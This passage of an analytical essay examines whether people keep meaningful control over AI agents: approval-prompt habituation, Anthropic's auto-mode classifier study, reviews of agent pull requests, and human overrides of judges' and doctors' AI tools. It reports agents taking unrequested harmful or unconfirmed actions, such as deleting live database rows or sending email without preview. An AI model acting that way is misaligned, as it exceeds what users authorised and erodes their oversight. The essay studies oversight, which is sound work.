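*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) comes closer, because people searched for live events and put a value on what they found. The average value was $27.93 with filters, $24.97 with a chat and $30.44 with both. Only the difference between the chat alone and the combination was statistically significant. People who had only the chat were also less satisfied with the event they chose than people who had filters. One possible reason is that filters remind people of things they care about, such as distance or start time, while in a chat they have to think of these themselves.

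An assistant can also change people's preferences by the way it asks about them. If it asks "Would you like an early flight, so you can relax before your meeting?", it has already given the traveller a reason to say yes. Her answer then reflects partly what she wanted and partly how the question was worded. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what she wanted before the conversation.

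### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies only an assistant's manner and then records whether people keep the right to approve its actions. Yazan and colleagues varied only the assistant's warmth, but their participants couldn't give up the final choice. The investment game and robot adviser experiments involved something like handing over a decision, but both changed several features of the interface at once. *Delegating or Doing?* includes a condition in which users choose between a conversational and a graphical interface. That is a choice about how to work, and someone who instructs an agent by chat may still insist on approving the result.

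Researchers could test this in an experiment with a travel assistant and real vouchers. Participants would first rank a set of trips to show their preferences. The assistant would then collect the details of a new trip through a plain form, a neutral chat or a warm chat, with a spoken version of each chat if the budget allows. In every version, it would ask the same questions, make the same proposals and be right equally often. Before making any decisions, participants would see how often it had been right.

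Before seeing any proposal, each participant would choose between "ask me before you book" and "book without asking". As in the control premium experiments, the researchers would repeat this choice with different bonuses for letting the assistant book alone, for example 0, 25, 50 or 100 cents, and carry out one of the participant's choices at random. If conversation makes people hand over the choice itself, users of the warm chat should accept a smaller bonus to give up approval than users of the neutral chat. A difference between the neutral chat and the form would suggest that dialogue itself affects the choice.

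Everyone would then review some proposals, including people who had preferred not to. Otherwise each group's reviewers would be only the people who had insisted on approval, and they are probably more careful than the rest. A few proposals would contain a planted fault, such as an airport that the participant had ruled out. If warmth doesn't change the price of approval but leads people to approve more faulty proposals, then people keep the right to decide but use it less well.

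Another group would have a free conversation with the assistant, which could ask follow-up questions. If the assistant's proposals match participants' earlier rankings better than proposals based on the fixed questions do, the conversation has helped the result reflect their judgement, even if they approve more of the proposals without reading them.

The researchers could also let people change their minds. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a product with a search page or a chat, learned that some products had been secretly promoted, and then chose again. Participants in the travel experiment would similarly learn about the planted faults and set the approval option a second time. If the warm chat's users were slower to take approval back after the same faults, its manner would have kept them delegating for longer despite its mistakes.

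## What happens to approval once people use it daily

An approval prompt is an assistant's request for permission to take one specific action. Programmers see many of them because coding agents, which write and run software, often need approval before they edit a file, install a package or run a command. Nearly all of these requests are harmless. People respond less and less to a prompt that recurs often and almost never matters, an effect psychologists call habituation. By the end of the day, a programmer may be approving requests without reading them, but each approval still authorizes the action.

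### Why people stop reading

Suppose a programmer's agent asks for approval 100 times a day, one request in 500 is harmful, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. Checking every request takes her 33 minutes a day, or nearly three hours per working week, and catches one harmful request a week on average. She doesn't know in advance how serious the harm would be. Three hours of checking is worth it to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to prevent the deletion of a file she can restore in ten minutes.

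Her experience also encourages her to approve requests without reading them. The result is the same 499 times out of 500 as if she had read them, and she saves 20 seconds each time. She may go for days without any sign that she has become careless.

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed a visual target 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of the trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. Trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and researchers have found it hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for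 rare and common targets and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. Approving a command is harder in one respect, because the programmer must also work out what the command would do.

Doctors have faced a similar choice for decades, because prescribing software warns them about allergies and other dangers but lets them override the warning. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Many of those alerts were too unspecific to be useful, so an override was not necessarily a mistake. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may be overloaded, with too much work to tell useful alerts from useless ones, or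 desensitised, having seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it. A lighter workload should help with overload but may do little for desensitisation.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One in three said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because few people like to admit this. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

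People were also more careful with some requests than others. When a request would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges, 76.6% said they checked it more closely, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the prompt shows which requests are risky, but many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully doesn't make a programmer any safer.

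### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. Users also began 25% of interactive sessions with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Nearly half of active users had written a rule that let some of these commands run without approval.

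Users keep the final choice over each action even when they approve 97% of prompts, but they give it up when they switch prompts off. The approval rate covers only prompts that people still saw, so it leaves out much of what users did after losing patience with prompts.

No approval rate, including 97%, proves by itself that users were careless. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made better requests, or that different people were using it.

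Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic compares these rates and suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. The plan rejections show that people are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language before the work begins, and a user may reject one just to add a requirement she forgot to mention. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do, whether or not they are a good way to ask for approval.

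### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people were approving prompts carelessly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

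Anthropic compared the testers with the automated check in its "auto mode", where a classifier screens each action before it runs. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier caught it 89% of the time.

Anthropic reports how many commands each side alone caught, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

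| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone (89.0%). The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 instead of six, which suggests that commands that got past the check were also harder for people to recognise. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual commands could account for the pattern.

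This calculation assumes that people see every prompt and pay as little attention as these testers did. People might add more if they saw only the few actions that the check flagged as doubtful, because harmful requests would make up a larger share of what they saw.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed the same. This is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. So the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

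Habituation during the session can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands, though. Even early on, they caught only about 17%, a few points above their overall rate. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to care.

The testers had little reason to check commands carefully. A command that wipes a test machine does the tester no harm, while refusing it may delay the end of a paid session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. The testers may have reasoned the same way. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful, but a developer working on her own company's database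 would probably still catch more than the testers' 13.6%. Nobody has published a comparable test with a developer's own data at stake.

Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, and the result supports a decision the company had other reasons to make, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic doesn't say how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The 89% is hard to judge without that figure, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. Simon Willison, a software developer who doesn't share Anthropic's stake in the result, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for confirmation don't make people behave safely, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

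Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, but they also chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been working on riskier systems. An AI model also did the grading. The figures support the claim that manual approval often fails in practice, but they don't reliably show how much safer auto mode is.

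### When people do refuse

People refused far more often in another artificial setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these while allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions. The unrequested action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Only seven people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

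These participants had nothing at stake either, so the lack of consequences can't fully explain why the professional testers approved nearly everything. Participants in Yan's simulation should have refused more than a third of the actions, while the testers had one planted command in a whole session. Yan's simulation also had only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. Rarity, repetition and technical wording could each account for some of the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much.

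People who wanted to be asked still often said yes. Yan let another group of 35 set rules in advance to always allow, always ask about or never allow each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its task, they approved two-thirds of them (133 of 199). They had kept the final choice, yet they felt only about as much in control as the people who had blocked more. Some may have liked the extra help even though it went beyond their instructions. That is less likely for reading their private messages, but 17 of the 23 people the assistant asked allowed it.

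### A new default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option that administrators had to approve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that it had become the default in Claude Code. The change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and users could still choose another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those plans.

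If users leave the setting alone, the software now makes the final choice on most actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can also watch the agent and interrupt it, as most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

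The wider rollout reaches people who use an assistant for things other than code, but the published comparison covers only Claude Code. A check that catches a command to delete a database may be worse at catching an email that will offend a customer. People may also be better at judging the email than the command.

### Reviewing finished code

People also approve an agent's work after it is finished. Agents often submit code to a shared project as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025.

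Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten steps of experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first step to 42.4% in the last, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

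Reviewers may be approving more code because of habituation, if they have stopped reading closely and are letting more bad code through. But they may also be right to approve more, either because the agents have improved or because reviewers have learned that the code is better than they had feared.

In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.8% of human-written ones in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than human-written code, because approval of human-written code had fallen. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller. These comparisons rule out a general increase in leniency and smaller pull requests as explanations, but better agents would produce the same pattern, and all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

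Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because comments fell as approval rose. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, checking a reliable subordinate less is sensible.

Fewer comments may not mean less inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers leave an average of 0.3 comments when they approve and 1.3 when they don't, and that these averages stay constant. If approval rises from 27.9% to 42.4%, the overall average falls from 1.02 comments to 0.88, even though nobody reads less carefully. That is about two-thirds of the drop that Yu and colleagues found, so the study's link between more approval and fewer comments could arise in this way.

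The typical pull request waited 3.9 hours for review in a reviewer's early period and 13.5 hours in the later one. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog, which could push people to approve hastily. But these times are counted from when the agent submits the code, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. One could track what share of approved changes later needed repair. If that share rose as reviewers gained experience, they were probably approving too easily; if it stayed level or fell, their growing trust did little harm. The study is good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they get used to it, but weak evidence that they are wrong to do so. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the time, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

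### Regret without an error

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied people whose agent didn't stop to ask for approval. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and run commands, for five everyday tasks. The documents were fictional and the email account was a test account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

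| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to hand in | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the agent had created a risk in the email task by sending the message without asking for confirmation. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is when people regret an agent's action because it went beyond what they would have authorised, even though the agent made no error. It also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

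The students had, however, told the agent to send the email. One acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have stopped first, in case they wanted to add or remove something. So even after telling the agent to send the email, the students expected to read the text and make a final decision before it went out. The email's quality may also have contributed to their objections, since it received the lowest rating for success.

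Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. They point out that the assignment task had the highest stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. But in that task the agent only identified the file and didn't submit it, so the students still had the final choice. An agent that submitted the wrong version might have upset them more than the email did. All the students also did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which happened to send email without a preview.

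Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students and chose 20 of them as participants. Of the students surveyed, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system and 33% preferred mostly manual control. Only 6% wanted to delegate fully, and 5% wanted to do everything themselves. After completing five tasks, the participants agreed strongly that they would rather approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), and 15 of them asked for better previews.

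An automated check for dangerous or unrequested actions would probably not have prevented their regret, because the email was harmless and the students had requested it. They wanted to read it first because they might have changed their minds. But each session lasted about 45 minutes and involved one email, so the study can't show whether the same students would still read the preview after approving 200 emails.

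## Professionals who are required to make the final decision

Some people can't give up the final choice because the law or their employer assigns it to them. A judge who sees a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk still has to decide on bail, and a doctor who consults a chatbot still has to make the diagnosis. They have formal authority, but their own judgement may not determine the outcome.

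When a professional agrees with a machine's recommendation, the outcome is the same as if the machine had decided alone, so she can improve on the machine's decisions only by overriding some of them. Suppose a judge overrides 25 of 100 recommendations. If she is right in 15 of those cases and wrong in 10, she makes five fewer errors than if she had followed every recommendation.

Most field evidence on overrides comes from statistical tools that produce a score but don't converse or write explanations. This evidence therefore shows how professionals treat advice that isn't fluently worded.

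### Child-welfare screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the system marks the report for mandatory investigation, although a worker can still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

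In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a software fault that gave some cases the wrong score. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken marks.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

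It is harder to say whether these overrides helped children. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. In the same group, more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked out families who needed help. The figures can't show what happened to children whose cases the workers rejected.

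The workers were also well placed to judge independently. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the county's records themselves, and had made these decisions before the score existed. Someone whose only information comes from an AI assistant has none of these advantages.

A randomised trial in another county offers stronger evidence about outcomes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who chose which families to investigate (N = 4,681). For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a risk score. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions and could ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before.

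The teams did not get this result by following the score, since they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the tool left them more attention for other information, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse. They used statistical modelling for this estimate because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

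### Judges with a pretrial score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a risk score changes these decisions. The score estimates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and comes with a recommendation. Court staff gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released people on a signature 74.8% of the time without the score and 74.4% of the time with it.

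Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. About 70% of the overrides in the second group were more lenient than the recommendation.

To know whether an override was right, one would have to know what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Nobody can observe this, but random assignment makes it possible to compare error rates:

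1. Researchers can see one kind of error directly, when the judge releases someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a crime.
2. The other kind is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The number of such errors equals all the people who would have behaved well, minus those whom the judge released.
3. On average, the share of people who would have behaved well is the same in both groups, because chance decided who was in which. This unknown share therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

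Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not reduce the judge's error rate. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting both missed court dates and violent crime, largely through unnecessary cash bail. The judge must therefore have been right more often than the recommendation when they differed.

This calculation treats an unnecessary bail order and a missed court date as equally serious, though a community may not. The trial also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties, where judges overrode the tool mostly in the opposite direction. In 46.1% of all cases in which judges saw the score, they imposed cash bail although the tool recommended release. The share was 52.7% in cases where they didn't see the score. *Man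 and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Doctors advised by a language model

A language model gives reasons along with its recommendation, and doctors can question it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of physicians using such models. In the first, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. In a third, from 2026, physicians did better with AI whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the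 AI alone in any of the three trials.

Those trials tested ordinary advice, but in others researchers deliberately added errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

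Physicians scored 84.9% on average with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

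A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from a newer model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings evidently helped, but part of the improvement may have come from physicians relying on the three other models' judgement instead of the first model's.

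Doctors who form their own opinion first can still give up a correct answer after seeing an AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

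In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source supported it, they kept their own in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues see this as a danger of citations that seem to support a wrong answer. But the physicians judged the support themselves, and those the answer had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. To test whether the citations changed the physicians' decisions, an experiment would have to assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random.

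Errors also get through in ordinary practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. But in 118 records, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was gone from the final version. These counts don't show how serious each risk was or what happened to the patients, and there was no comparison group.

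Oversight worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of cardiologists. The cardiologists reported significant invented content in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually identified it, and they made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The 6.5% figure comes from their own reports, so it may leave out inventions that no one noticed.

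None of this establishes that fluent writing is what misleads doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. It also describes an experiment in which suggestions with no written explanation misled radiologists, at least after a run of correct ones. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Each suggestion was just a category on a standard scale, and the first ten were all correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

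Some doctors are themselves wary of fluent answers. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee general practitioners in Germany described well-worded answers as persuasive, and three recalled times when an answer had nearly influenced them strongly. Most of the trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs. One ruled out ever simply adopting an AI's answer, but the physicians in the experiments might well have said the same.

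### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed each performance difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). They published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

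| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly on older AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, therefore, AI helps people, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 review found that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

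In one of the reviewed experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. If people and the AI made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI would be right on about 33 of those. Assuming people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, their 69% accuracy means they ended up right on only about 29 of the 48. They would have done better to follow the AI every time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

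If that is right, requiring a person to decide will reduce accuracy more as AI improves, unless people also get better at choosing what to override. Dividing the work might help. In the update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments differed in other ways too.

The update's main finding rests on a small part of its evidence, because only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an employer has to know in advance which one is better, and in a small experiment the higher of two measured scores is often partly luck. The comparisons measure only task performance, which is just one reason to want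 a human to make the decision.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a lender cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee sign every refusal. The employee's involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

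In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to companies that supply scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer properly for the decision, since the lender doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

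This test concerns real authority, because it depends on what determines the outcome rather than who signs the letter. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of influence. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so seeing it changed the rate of agreement by less than six percentage points. A lender could measure how much its staff rely on the score in the same way, by withholding it from them in a random sample of applications.

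Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or assist judges, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

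For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, for which two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch. The physicians who missed planted errors in ChatGPT's advice had been trained to evaluate it and could disregard it at any time. A similar arrangement might therefore satisfy much of the article and still leave patients exposed to such errors.

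These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

### Objections to human oversight, and a reply

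*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe a role for people when governments use algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research shows people do badly. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who used it.

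The trials with planted errors support Green's claim about human ability, but the results for the social workers and the Wisconsin judge count against it as a general claim. The difference may lie in what each group knew. The social workers had case files and callers' accounts that the tool left out, and the bail recommendation was weak compared with an experienced judge's own judgment. Green's remedy doesn't depend on people always failing. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public should then have a say. An agency could offer evidence like Grimon and Mills's trial.

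Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with little warning to handle a confusing situation. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. A clinician in Kenya who signs a note containing the model's harmful advice is in a similar position, since the patient's record will show the clinician's decision.

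Legal scholars reply that catching errors is only one purpose of human review. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list others, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and making someone answerable for the result. The GDPR reflects some of these aims. Where it permits a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

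Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan because she missed three payments, and she explains that she was in hospital at the time. An employee who can hear this and change the decision is useful to her even if he is worse than the system at predicting defaults in general, because he has information that it lacked. He also only needs to review the decisions that people appeal. People are more likely to appeal wrong decisions, so errors should be more common among the cases he sees, which makes it easier to stay attentive than when nearly every decision is right.

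The reply has limits. An appeal protects only those who learn of a decision and have time to challenge it. Elish's objection still applies if the employee has ten seconds per case or needs permission to disagree, because the bank can then hold him responsible for decisions he had no real power to change. A human decision also doesn't guarantee a hearing. In the Utah trial, judges made every initial bail decision from a file, with no statement from the defendant or a lawyer.

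## Designing the point at which a person decides

A bank employee who has ten seconds and a score can change less than one who has ten minutes and a file. The designers of an AI assistant set similar conditions for its users by deciding when it asks, what it shows and what the user can change. For example, an assistant booking a flight to Lisbon could ask the traveller before it searches, or only before it pays for the 07:15. It could show just the price, or also the baggage rule and the flights it rejected. It could let her answer only yes or no, or also let her change the departure time.

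*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven computer use agents, which operate websites and apps by clicking and typing as a person would. It then lists user controls, including stopping the agent, taking over from it, returning to an earlier step, editing its plan, and granting permission according to how much an action matters.

### Act, ask or do nothing

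Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out when an assistant should ask the user before acting. He described LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read the email a user had open and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or filled in an appointment for her to correct.

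His rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. An option's expected value is p times its value if she wants the action, plus (1 − p) times its value if she doesn't. The values below are invented for the flight booking.

| Option | If she wants the booking | If she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
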